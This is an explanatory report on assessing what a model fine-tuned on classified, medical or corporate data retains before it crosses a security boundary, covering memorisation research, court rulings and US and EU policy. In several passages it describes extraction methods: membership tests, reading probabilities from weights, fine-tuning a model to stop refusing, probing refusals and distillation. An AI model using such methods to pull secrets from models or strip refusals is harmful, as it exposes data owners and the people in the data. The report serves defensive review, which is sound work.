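# Checking what a trained model retains before moving it across a security boundary

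## Trained models, their training data and the boundaries they cross

An AI model trained on sensitive data, such as classified reports, patient records or a company's internal files, may retain some of that data. This causes little trouble while the model stays where the data are. But the owner may want to move it across a security boundary, the line between an environment cleared to hold certain data and one that is not, such as a classified network and an unclassified one. Somebody then has to judge what people on the other side could learn about the data from the model, and nobody can do that simply by reading through it.

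### What training does to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and out comes a probability for every token that might follow. The numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities are its weights, or parameters. Training sets them. The software feeds the model a passage, compares its predictions with the token that really comes next, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the true token a low probability. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. One such step replaces the weights θ with

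θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the passages used in that step, ∇L (the gradient) lists how the loss responds to each weight, and η is a small step size.

Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure from the weights of an existing model, using a smaller, specialised dataset. Each step makes the model slightly more likely to produce the wording of that dataset. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model made by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, on 1.6 million records from military documentation and websites.

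In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, US Army program manager Brandon Stackpole describes a longer training sequence for classified work. The model trains first on unclassified military text, then on classified libraries inside an air-gapped system (one with no connection to outside networks), and finally on feedback from cleared analysts who correct and rank its answers. This feedback is also training data, so if an analyst corrects an answer by supplying a classified fact, that fact enters training even if it appears in none of the libraries.

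Engineers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. In low-rank adaptation, a common design, the model computes with W + BA, where W is a grid of weights in the base model and BA is a correction, the product of two much thinner grids. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If the short side of B and A is 16, together they hold only 131,072, less than 1% as many. The owner can store the adapter as a separate file and detach it later. Once an engineer adds BA into W, however, the merged file looks like any other set of weights, and nothing in it distinguishes the base model's weights from the correction.

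Training software also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment in training. A clean checkpoint is one saved before the model or any of its ancestors was trained on the sensitive data. A model inherits the effects of whatever training shaped its starting weights, so showing that a checkpoint is clean requires its lineage, the record of every model, dataset and training run from which it descends. A checkpoint saved so that training can resume usually also includes running averages of recent gradients, which the software computed from the sensitive passages, so an owner who agrees to hand over "the checkpoint" should know which files that includes.

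### Why nobody can redact a file of weights

A censor can black out a name in a document because the name sits in a particular place. Weights have no such places. After T steps of plain fine-tuning, the weights are

θ_T = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where θ₀ is the starting model and each g is the gradient from one step. The file stores only the total. One report's contribution lies scattered across most of the weights, mixed with the contributions of every other report.

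A log of every gradient would not be enough to remove a report's influence from a trained model. Each gradient depends on the weights at that step, so a report used early in training affects every later gradient. Subtracting the report's own gradients leaves those later effects in place. To get the weights that training would have produced without the report, the owner generally has to train again without it.

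Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base reveals the total change exactly, but as billions of small differences that contain no sentences for a reviewer to remove. Searching the model file for a codename will find nothing, even if the model can produce that codename when prompted. Evidence about what a model retains has to come from testing the model or from the history of how its owner made it.

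### From a classified network to a lower one

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, copies of the models would be trained on this data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Trials on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery would come first.

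Companies' models were already running on classified networks by then, but they only read classified documents and were not trained on them. When a model reads a document, the text is part of its input for that session and the weights don't change. If the operator deletes the session and keeps no logs, the document is gone. Training, however, changes the weights, and the change stays for every later user.

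Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees more risk of a leak inside the Defense Department than to the public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. He reasons that the trained models would stay in military hands, so the public would not be querying them, but if the whole department used one model, staff could receive information above their clearance. Information would then cross a security boundary without anyone moving the model.

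Intelligence agencies divide their secrets internally for this reason. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured. Raymond imagines an analyst assigned to Iraq who asks a model trained on everything for the real names of agents in Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." The usual alternative to training on secrets is retrieval, in which the secrets stay in a separate library and the system fetches only the documents each user may see. The model then has no secrets in its weights to leak, but it also lacks the fluency in the material that training might bring.

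Some designs combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Stackpole's fine-tuned model, for example, must find and cite a document before it answers. This rule should make its answers more reliable, but it doesn't change the weights, which were trained on classified data. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the rule.

Since March, public reporting has mostly concerned deployment:

- In May the War Department, as the Pentagon now styles itself, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 more restricted data, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains.
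- In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos said they would run CoreWeave's AI platform inside sealed government facilities for classified intelligence, a plan that Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes.
- On August 31 versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI portal. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, notes that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

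The military-tuned models described in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, are these GenAI.mil versions, so they are on the unclassified side. In the same September article, Emil Michael, a senior official, said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. If the department had trained those models on classified data, it would have had to guard or destroy the weights after the switch.

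No public report appears to say that training on classified data has begun, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the subject is secret and little is disclosed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained contracts through a lawsuit. They were heavily redacted but show that all four companies involved agreed to a two-way exchange of data with the department. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to tell the public more, as its predecessor had.

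### From a hospital to the outside, and from a company to a partner

Medical researchers often work in a trusted research environment, a secure facility where they analyse confidential data and staff check everything that leaves. If a table shows that three people in a small town have a rare disease, staff can merge the row with another or refuse to release it. A researcher who has trained a model on patient notes may also want to take the model out, to test it on another hospital's patients or to publish it. Staff must check the model too, but they can't use their usual method because its weights contain no rows to merge.

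Companies face this problem when they share a model with a customer, supplier or joint venture. German imagines a law firm training a model on its case documents, or a drug company training one on its internal research reports, and a competitor then getting access to the model. He warns that the right prompts could reveal any file used in training. That is a fair warning about what might happen, but it overstates what usually happens, because how much comes out varies greatly with the model and the data.

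Three US nuclear weapons laboratories have built a prototype language model together without pooling their documents, Sandia Lab News (2025) reports. They used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, which the partners combine into one model. The laboratories present this as a way to protect each site's data. It does keep the documents on site, but because the weights are computed from those documents, partners may still be able to learn something about the documents from the weights.

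### What the receiver gets

An owner can hand over a model in several forms, which differ mainly in the access they give. With black-box access, the receiver can only query the model, sending text and getting text back, sometimes with probabilities. White-box access means holding the weights. The distinction matters to buyers as well as reviewers. After the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, Shanahan, a former defense AI official, told DefenseScoop that he wanted to know whether the vendors had supplied their raw model weights.

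| What crosses | What the receiver can do | What the owner still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Run the model without limit, compute the probability it gives to any text, inspect its internal values, train it further | Nothing technical; only a contract restrains the receiver |
| Adapter | The same, after joining it to the base model | The base model, if it is private |
| Query access | Send prompts and collect answers | The weights, the logs, any filters, and the power to cut access |
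| Smaller model trained on the outputs | Everything in the first row, but only with the smaller model | The original weights, and the choice of outputs used for training |

Sending only an adapter protects nothing if the base model is open-weight, however small the adapter file is. Anybody can download the base, so the receiver can attach the adapter and have the whole model. Likewise, someone who receives the full weights can subtract the public base and isolate exactly what fine-tuning changed.

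Query access gives the owner much more control, since the owner can watch for suspicious prompts and stop answering. But a patient user can still collect answers and train a model on them, a technique called distillation. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. An owner can also distil a model on purpose, screening its outputs before a smaller model is trained on them. This has the great advantage that a reviewer can read the training text. However, the reviewer can only catch what they recognise, and a sensitive fact may be spread over many harmless-looking answers.

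Moving weights into a secure environment is easier than moving them out. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a plan to install open models in air-gapped government systems, with the customers keeping control of the weights. These weights were trained before any contact with the customers' data, so they cannot reveal anything about it when they arrive. Once a copy has been fine-tuned on that data inside the system, it could.

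### An invented example

Suppose an agency downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 50,000 sensitive reports. The reports average 400 tokens each, a little under a page of text, and total 20 million tokens. Secret A appears in one report and Secret B appears in 300. The agency wants to give the model to a partner who would find it useful but is not cleared for the reports.

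Stored at two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. The reports the agency is trying to protect take up roughly 80 megabytes as plain text, so the model file is some 200 times larger, and its size alone cannot rule out that it contains the secrets. The two secrets also had very different chances of being retained. A single pass through the training data includes one report containing secret A and 300 containing secret B, or 0.6% of the collection, so a test that finds B might well miss A.

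The agency can use the model it originally downloaded as a clean checkpoint, provided that its developer never had the reports or anything derived from them. The agency can compare the original's behaviour with the trained model's, or start again from the original without the reports. But the partner can download the same original, and if the agency hands over full weights, the partner can make the same comparison, including with methods that researchers invent years later. Even a friendly partner could carelessly lose the weights to somebody hostile.

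How much risk the agency may accept depends on the rules governing its data. Before it can measure that risk, it has to decide what counts as a leak: the model reciting secret A word for word, confirming it when somebody guesses it, or merely answering a related question better than the original model would.

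## What it means for a model to retain information

Whether any of these counts as a leak depends on what the original model would have output. A model's retained information is what someone can learn about the sensitive data from that model but not from a model trained without the data. The comparison is needed because a model can output a secret that it didn't learn from the reports.

Suppose secret A is the town where the agency keeps a safe house, in a country with 1,000 towns. A tester asks the fine-tuned model for the town, and it answers correctly. This may be luck, since a model that picked towns at random would be right about once in 1,000 tries, and a tester who asks often enough will get a correct answer. The town may also have appeared in a newspaper article that the original model's developer collected from the web. Or the model may have inferred it, since a safe house needs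 an airport and a border nearby and few towns have both. In all three cases, the original model would name the town just as often, and the partner can download that model.

Testing whether a model retains exact wording also requires comparing training passages with passages it never saw. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a passage does not prove memorisation, because people can coax a language model into outputting almost any text. They trained models on web text without duplicates, then gave them the first 32 tokens of passages and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes therefore came from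 a general ability to predict text, but a tester who tried only training passages would have counted them as leaks.

Morris and colleagues measure retention in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers. If p is the probability that each model gives to a piece of text, then

retained bits = log₂ [ max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference ]

where the reference is the model used for comparison. Picking one town out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If the original gives the right town a probability of 1/1,000 and the fine-tuned model gives it 1/2, the fine-tuned model has retained about 9 of them. If the original already gave it 1/4, the gain is only one bit.

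The result depends heavily on the reference model. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference trained on a much larger collection that included the smaller model's training data. This helped them separate what a model had memorised about individual passages from what it had learned about language in general. A similar reference would mislead the agency, because a model trained on other secret reports would contain many of the same secrets, and the formula would count these as general knowledge. The agency needs a reference trained on none of the reports. The original model qualifies, but fine-tuning on any military prose makes a model better at predicting military prose, so a second copy fine-tuned on similar public documents would give a fairer comparison.

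The amount of data the reference leaves out also matters. Counterfactual memorisation, an established measure, captures the effect of removing a single record. This works for secret A, which is in one report. Secret B is in 300, and a model trained without one of them would be just as likely to output it. Removing the reports one at a time would therefore suggest that the model had retained almost nothing from any of them. To test whether the model has retained B, the agency has to leave out all 300 together.

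### Five things a model can retain

Suppose secret B is that heavy rain blinds a certain foreign radar. The table gives a test for each kind of retained information. The tester also runs each test on the reference, and only the difference between the two results counts.

| Retained information | Test on the agency's model | What the receiver could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | Enter the first half of the report containing secret A and see whether the second half comes out word for word | The agency's exact words, which may point to its source |
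| A fact in any wording | Ask what weather stops the radar, using phrases that appear in no report | Secret B |
| Membership of a record | Check whether the model finds a stolen foreign memo that was in its training data more predictable than a similar memo that was not | That the agency has the memo |
| A property of the whole dataset | Request 1,000 reports on no particular subject and count how many concern one port | What the agency was watching |
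| A sensitive skill | Enter shipping manifests written after training and see whether the model picks out disguised arms cargoes | How to do the agency's work, or how to evade it |

A model can retain one of these without the others. Morris and colleagues found cases in which their models reproduced no training passages, yet a membership test scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Revealing membership can be harmful even though the tester must already have the record. For example, the ministry that wrote the stolen memo already has the text, but it could learn from the test that someone had taken it.

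If the agency's model retained nothing from fine-tuning, it would behave just like the original, and the partner would have no reason to want it. The agency therefore has to decide which kinds of retention it will accept. The researchers' distinction between "unintended memorisation" of particular data and "generalisation", the learning of broader patterns, isn't enough to settle this, because the port and the method for spotting arms cargoes are both broad patterns and both may be secret.

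### Secrets that no document contains

Several unclassified facts can add up to a classified one. Security officials may classify the combination even when every part is public, which they call classification by compilation. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who then led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, gave an example in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (February 2024), in which scraps of operational information together reveal where a unit will be and when. Maintenance manuals could have the same effect. Lugo could not yet officially call compilation a problem with language models, but he worried about their speed and the amount of material they can draw on.

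An essay on a Canisius University blog uses a toy example to show a model inferring something its documents don't state. The author wrote descriptions of two imaginary creatures, Omigars and Drevils, and gave both to ChatGPT. When asked a question that drew on both, ChatGPT answered that Omigars might not welcome the Drevils' barking, which neither description stated. Combining facts from documents supplied to a model is easier than combining facts from its training, but the author expects trained models to make such connections too. Older inference software followed a limited set of rules that people had written and could check, but nobody can list every answer a language model might give. The author considers having a more highly classified model check the answers, but notes that once it flagged an answer as top secret, the lower model would itself become top secret and have to go offline.

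Suppose one of the agency's reports mentions a fuel order, another a road closure and a third cancelled leave. None of these facts is secret alone, but together they reveal the date a unit will move. If the fine-tuned model can state the date and the original model can't, the fine-tuned model has retained it. No single report states the date, so a search of all 50,000 reports would not find it and there is no one report to delete. The model may also supply only two of the facts to a partner who already has the third and can then work out the date. Agency testers who don't know what the partner knows could easily miss this.

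If the original model can infer the date from public sources, withholding the agency's fine-tuned model won't protect the date. But the fine-tuned model may assign the date a higher probability than the original does, and the partner could take that as confirmation. The formula counts this increase in probability as retained information.

### Revealing categories and telling refusals

The agency might also use satellite photographs to train an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into fixed categories. The model file may include a list of category names, and the receiver can learn what the agency looks for from a name such as "decoy missile launcher" without running the model. Removing the names does not help much, because the receiver can feed in assorted photographs, see which ones land in category 17, and work out what that category means.

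A reviewer could easily choose the wrong comparison in this case. The secret is the agency's choice of categories, which reveals its interests. A classifier trained on public photographs with the same categories would reveal the same interests, so comparing the two models would suggest that nothing had leaked from the sensitive photographs. "The sensitive data" must therefore include the labels and the design of the task, and the reference model must be one whose makers knew neither.

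Developers can also train a language model to decline certain questions. The agency's model might refuse to say where the safe house is, but the town may still be in the weights. A partner who holds the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 towns, or train the model to stop refusing. Even a partner who can only send questions might ask about every town and find that only one gets a refusal. So anyone who reports that a model retains nothing should specify what access the receiver has.

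### Could the reports fit in the weights?

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorise. They trained small models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers added strings until the total amount a model memorised stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of parameters, which gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

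At 3.6 bits each, the 8 billion weights in the example could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The reports take up 80 megabytes as plain text, so on this estimate they would fit 45 times over.

An adapter with 20 million parameters could hold 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. This is 11% of the size of the reports as plain text, but the adapter may still be able to hold all of them, because the base model already predicts much of their wording. A token to which the base model gives a probability of 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits to specify. The reports have 20 million tokens, one per parameter, so they fit if the average token takes fewer than 3.6 bits. The agency can measure this average by computing the base model's loss on the reports in bits per token. The reports would take up 7.5 megabytes at 3 bits per token, but at 4 bits they would take up 10 megabytes and exceed the adapter's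 capacity.

That is too close to rely on, and the estimate of 3.6 is uncertain. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter, at which the adapter could hold two thirds of the reports if they need 3 bits per token. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to random labels and gets 0.78 to 0.83 bits, enough for about a quarter of the reports. Both papers caution that they measured what their models did store, which may be less than the most such models could store. The only firm limit is the adapter's file size, which at two bytes per weight is 40 megabytes, several times more than the compressed reports would need.

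The experiments also differ from the agency's situation in ways that could raise or lower the result. Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch for a million steps, whereas the agency starts from a model whose weights already hold a great deal, and it may go through its reports only a few times. The experimental models trained on the largest collections had not reached capacity by the end of training, apparently because they had seen each string too few times. None of the experiments tested an adapter attached to a large pretrained model. Capacity is also only a limit on what a model could store, so a model with room for every report may have memorised very few.

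The calculation cannot rule out that a model has retained an individual secret. Secret A takes about 10 bits, roughly the capacity of three parameters. Even the small adapter described earlier, with 131,072 weights, could hold about 47,000 secrets of that size. Showing that an adapter is too small to hold an agency's reports therefore gives the agency no reason to think that secret A is safe.

### Two courts on whether weights contain their training data

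In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers, both in copyright cases, to the question of what it means for a model to retain information.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it took place outside the UK, but kept its claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

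The Munich case, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics with simple questions such as what a song's words were. With web search switched off, the models returned recognisable versions. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I) held that the lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by chance, that the models therefore contained them, and that this was copying.

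OpenAI argued that users can get a model to produce almost anything. It showed the court 13 riddles, including 6 times 6 and another word for "breathless", whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because GEMA had not needed such elaborate prompts. They also held that nobody has to identify a separate record of a song inside the model to show that it contains a copy. An MP3 file throws away part of the sound and still counts as a copy, and some JPEG files scatter the parts of a picture throughout the file. In their view, a copy can exist even if extracting it requires full access to the weights.

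The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty never tried to prove that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. It argued that it didn't need to, because making the weights in the UK would have been an infringement (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). The London judge therefore had no evidence like GEMA's, and her finding should not be read as the result of a test. Two models can also differ in what they memorise, so both courts could be right about the facts before them.

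Legal scholars still disagree about the Munich reasoning. According to Förster (2026), Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Peukert has a point, since no weight in the file belongs to any one song. But the song's location in the file makes little practical difference to the songwriter if the model outputs the song in response to a plain question.

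Both cases went to appeal. *GEMA v OpenAI* is before Munich's Higher Regional Court. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short ruling of 16 December, the High Court judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal on a point she called "both novel and important". A key question, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal*, is whether something must store an actual copy to be an infringing one. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorisation as copying.

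Whatever the higher courts decide, copyright law can give an agency only limited guidance. It protects the wording of a work but leaves the information in it free for anyone to use, and a secret is information. The LG München I judgment itself distinguishes between extracting information from texts, which it allows, and absorbing whole works. The court's argument from length also doesn't apply to short secrets, because a model could plausibly produce the name of a town by chance, but not a whole song. To tell whether the model learned the name from the reports, the agency still has to query the original model.

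## The legal and policy standards for letting a model out

If the agency establishes that its model learned the town from the reports, it still has to decide whether the model may cross the security boundary. A useful fine-tuned model almost always retains some information from its training data, so the rules have to set an acceptable level of risk. They differ on who decides whether the risk is acceptable, what kind of attacker that person should consider, and who bears the burden of proof.

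### The "reasonable potential" test

The most direct rule for classified data is Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration.

Section D.7.a is based on the premise that data can change an AI. Each agency's chief AI officer must therefore decide whether each AI in the agency has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" any classified material it was exposed to. Free public models are exempt from the directive if an agency uses them on the same terms as the public and has not modified them. The model in the example is not exempt, because the agency fine-tuned it.

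If the officer's answer is yes, everything the model outputs takes the highest classification and the most restrictive handling markings in the data the model was exposed to. Suppose 49,999 of the agency's reports are secret and one is top secret. If an analyst asks the model to summarise a newspaper article, the summary starts out as top secret. Staff may label it differently where established classification guidance supports that. If the officer's answer is no, staff classify each output as they would comparable material produced without AI. A summary of a secret report is still secret, but a summary of a newspaper article usually isn't.

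The directive also requires that the computer system running a model be approved for the data the model is working with, any data it could reasonably reveal or recreate, and "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals". The last condition applies even when nobody can extract a single report from the model. For example, if the agency's model can pick out disguised arms cargoes, and the agency's ability to do this is secret, the model has to stay on a system approved for that secret. The same condition could apply to a model trained entirely on public data. An officer who finds no reasonable potential for the model to reveal the reports therefore still has to consider what its capabilities reveal, which tests for leaked text don't cover.

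The directive defines AI, using a definition from a US statute, but does not define "reasonable potential", "reveal", "recreate" or "exposed". Suppose testers find that the agency's model reproduces a paragraph from the report containing secret A once in every 10,000 attempts, and that the original model never does. A partner who makes 20,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of getting the paragraph at least once (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), but would still have to recognise it among the other outputs. Whether the potential is reasonable depends on how many attempts the partner can make and what the partner already knows, and the directive gives officers no instructions on either.

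The statutory definition of AI covers a whole machine-based system, which might include a filter that blocks any answer containing a codename. An officer could then fairly conclude that the system is unlikely to reveal codenames, but someone who receives only the weights doesn't get the filter. A finding about the system therefore shouldn't serve as permission to hand over the weights, and the officer should record which of the two the finding covers.

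The directive also doesn't describe an attacker. It refers to data to which the AI was exposed "by an authorized recipient of that intelligence", but this phrase most naturally describes the person who supplied the data rather than the person who might extract it. The directive also assigns no burden of proof, so the officer has to decide whether a model retains its data with no presumption either way.

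Other parts of the directive would help a reviewer gather evidence. Agencies must track each AI's origins throughout its life and enter every model in a central registry once ODNI has designated one. Officials must set minimum standards for documenting training data. Staff may use "malicious techniques" against an agency's AI only with advance approval from its chief AI officer, so a tester should get permission before trying to extract the reports.

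### Whether the directive still applies

To help with the undefined terms, the directive called for the chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies to develop "best practices or other guidelines" for judging whether an AI can reasonably reveal classified data. ODNI's public list of policy guidance has nothing numbered under directive 505. ODNI may have issued guidelines internally or under another title, but none appear to be available to outside reviewers. In March 2026 ODNI was still working on a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

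A House intelligence bill, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, also had a related section on harmonising policies for using classified data to train or refine AI models. None of the four sections in the AI subtitle of the Act that passed in December 2025 has that heading, according to the contents list published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025).

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that put the status of Directive 505 in doubt. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and "associated guidance", but does not list that guidance. Directive 505 might count because its stated purposes include advancing the goals of the 2024 memorandum, and it takes its minimum rules on risk management from that memorandum and a companion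 document.

There are better reasons to think that section D.7.a survived. The directive rests on the National Security Act, an intelligence authorisation law and Executive Order 12333, none of which depends on the rescinded memorandum, and the section on classification does not mention it. NSPM-11 separately orders agency heads to update their existing policies, which suggests that the president did not mean to cancel them all at once. ODNI also still lists directive 505, under a notice that its policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". None of this is conclusive, so a reviewer in an intelligence agency should get written confirmation from the agency's lawyers.

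A replacement may already exist but not be public. NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline, September 3, for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and for a classified annex. It set a 120-day deadline, October 3, for officials to submit standard methods of testing and evaluating AI. Those methods could include a test for retained information, but the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

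### Sharing a fine-tuned model with another agency

In October 2024, government lawyers dealt with a related problem in guidance on foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. Their main concern was the privacy of Americans. The guidance, archived by AGORA as *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), covers both models that an agency brings in and models that it has changed.

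For incoming models, the lawyers had to decide whether an agency that acquires a model also "collects" the personal information in its training data, which would trigger surveillance rules. They concluded that it generally doesn't, but the answer depends particularly on whether the agency can recover the training data in its original form, for instance by reverse engineering the model, and on whether it has the authority and intention to do so. This test suits an agency that must obey the law, but it would work poorly for judging a release, because a hostile receiver doesn't need authority and won't disclose what it intends to do.

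An agency that fine-tunes a model on information it has collected must follow its existing rules for using, searching and sharing that information. Some of those rules may apply to prompts, since asking the model a question can amount to searching the data. The guidance does not authorise an agency to give another intelligence agency or an outsider access to a model trained or fine-tuned on information that an intelligence agency collected. Any such proposal "will require separate consideration" under the relevant law and policy. The same applies to a model that an agency has connected to collected data without changing its weights.

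For the agency in the example, permission to train on the reports therefore doesn't include permission to give the partner the trained model. The guidance doesn't specify what evidence would justify approval, which attacker to consider, or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice, whoever proposes the sharing has to make the case for it.

Pressure to share models has grown. The December 2025 Act requires each intelligence agency's chief AI officer to adopt a policy to promote the sharing of "models and model weights" with other intelligence agencies that rely on common systems, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* records. NSPM-11 orders officials to start joint exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected parts of government networks. Both give officials a reason to favor approving a transfer, but neither overrides the protection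 of classified data. The Act calls for sharing "to the extent practical", and the exchanges must be consistent with applicable authorities.

The interim guidance may be more vulnerable to the June memorandum than directive 505 is, because it was written to accompany the policy that the president has now rescinded. The intelligence agencies' *AI Ethics* page still listed it in July 2026. Whether or not it still applies, the guidance never gave permission to share these models, and ending it wouldn't give permission either.

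### Are weights a new version of a secret document?

American officials classify information in two ways. An official with delegated power, called an original classification authority, decides that a particular fact needs protection. Anyone who later uses the fact must carry its label over to whatever they write, which is called derivative classification. Executive Order 13526, which governs the system, defines this as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. If an analyst reads in a secret report that heavy rain blinds a particular radar and puts this into a briefing in her own words, she must mark that part of the briefing as secret.

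If the agency's model states the same fact in an answer, the answer is plainly a restatement. The weights are harder to classify because the model may have retained nothing of the information it was trained on. If someone can recover the information from the weights, training has arguably generated it in a new form, much as encrypting a report does, and nobody would treat an encrypted report as unclassified merely because it looks like noise. Derivative classification therefore cannot settle the matter until whoever applies it knows what the model retains.

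Marking classified material portion by portion works less well for weights than for documents. An analyst can mark one paragraph secret and the next unclassified, so a colleague can later release the unclassified one. Weights can't be separated this way because the influence of each report in the training data is spread across them.

Under Directive 505, original classification authorities decide the classification of an AI, its contents, its outputs and its processes, and they may write their decisions into a security classification guide. They could declare in advance, for example, that any weights fine-tuned on reports from a certain programme are secret. Everyone else would then apply the guide without having to work out whether the weights count as a paraphrase of the reports. The directive also tells these officials to consider classification by compilation, which matters for secrets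 that no single report contains, such as the date of a unit's move.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, addressed AI in a notice dated March 30, 2026. ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside their agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. It advises agencies to involve their information, security and classification staff when deciding what a system may handle. The notice contains no test for whether weights trained on classified data are themselves classified.

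ISOO separates "open" AI systems, which may keep learning from their users, from "closed" ones, which stay fixed unless somebody deliberately changes them. A mixed type takes in outside information but doesn't pass on what users enter. A closed system can hold secrets just as well as an open one, so this distinction can't determine whether a model is safe to let out, though a reader could easily think it does. The agency's model would be closed once fine-tuning ended, which would reassure a user worried about future prompts. But it would already have been trained on the 50,000 reports, and moving it to the partner would also move any secrets it retained from them.

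### Personal data and patient records

European privacy law offers a more developed test. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could either extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The regulators rejected the idea that such a model is automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers.

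To estimate these likelihoods, a regulator considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on how much an attack would cost, how long it would take, the technology available and what other information an attacker might have. They also depend on the setting, because a model that anybody can download faces more attackers than one used by a few employees. Under the opinion, regulators should also consider people who were never supposed to have the model, so a developer can't rely on the intended recipient being trustworthy.

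The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documents, including records of how it chose and cleaned the data and how well the model resisted attacks. If the regulator can't confirm the claim from these, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This documentation requirement has no equivalent in Directive 505 and is probably the most useful thing an intelligence agency could borrow from data protection law. A model that isn't anonymous remains subject to that law, and its owner may still be able to share it lawfully, but someone who gives classified information to an uncleared partner can't remedy the disclosure by finding a legal basis afterwards.

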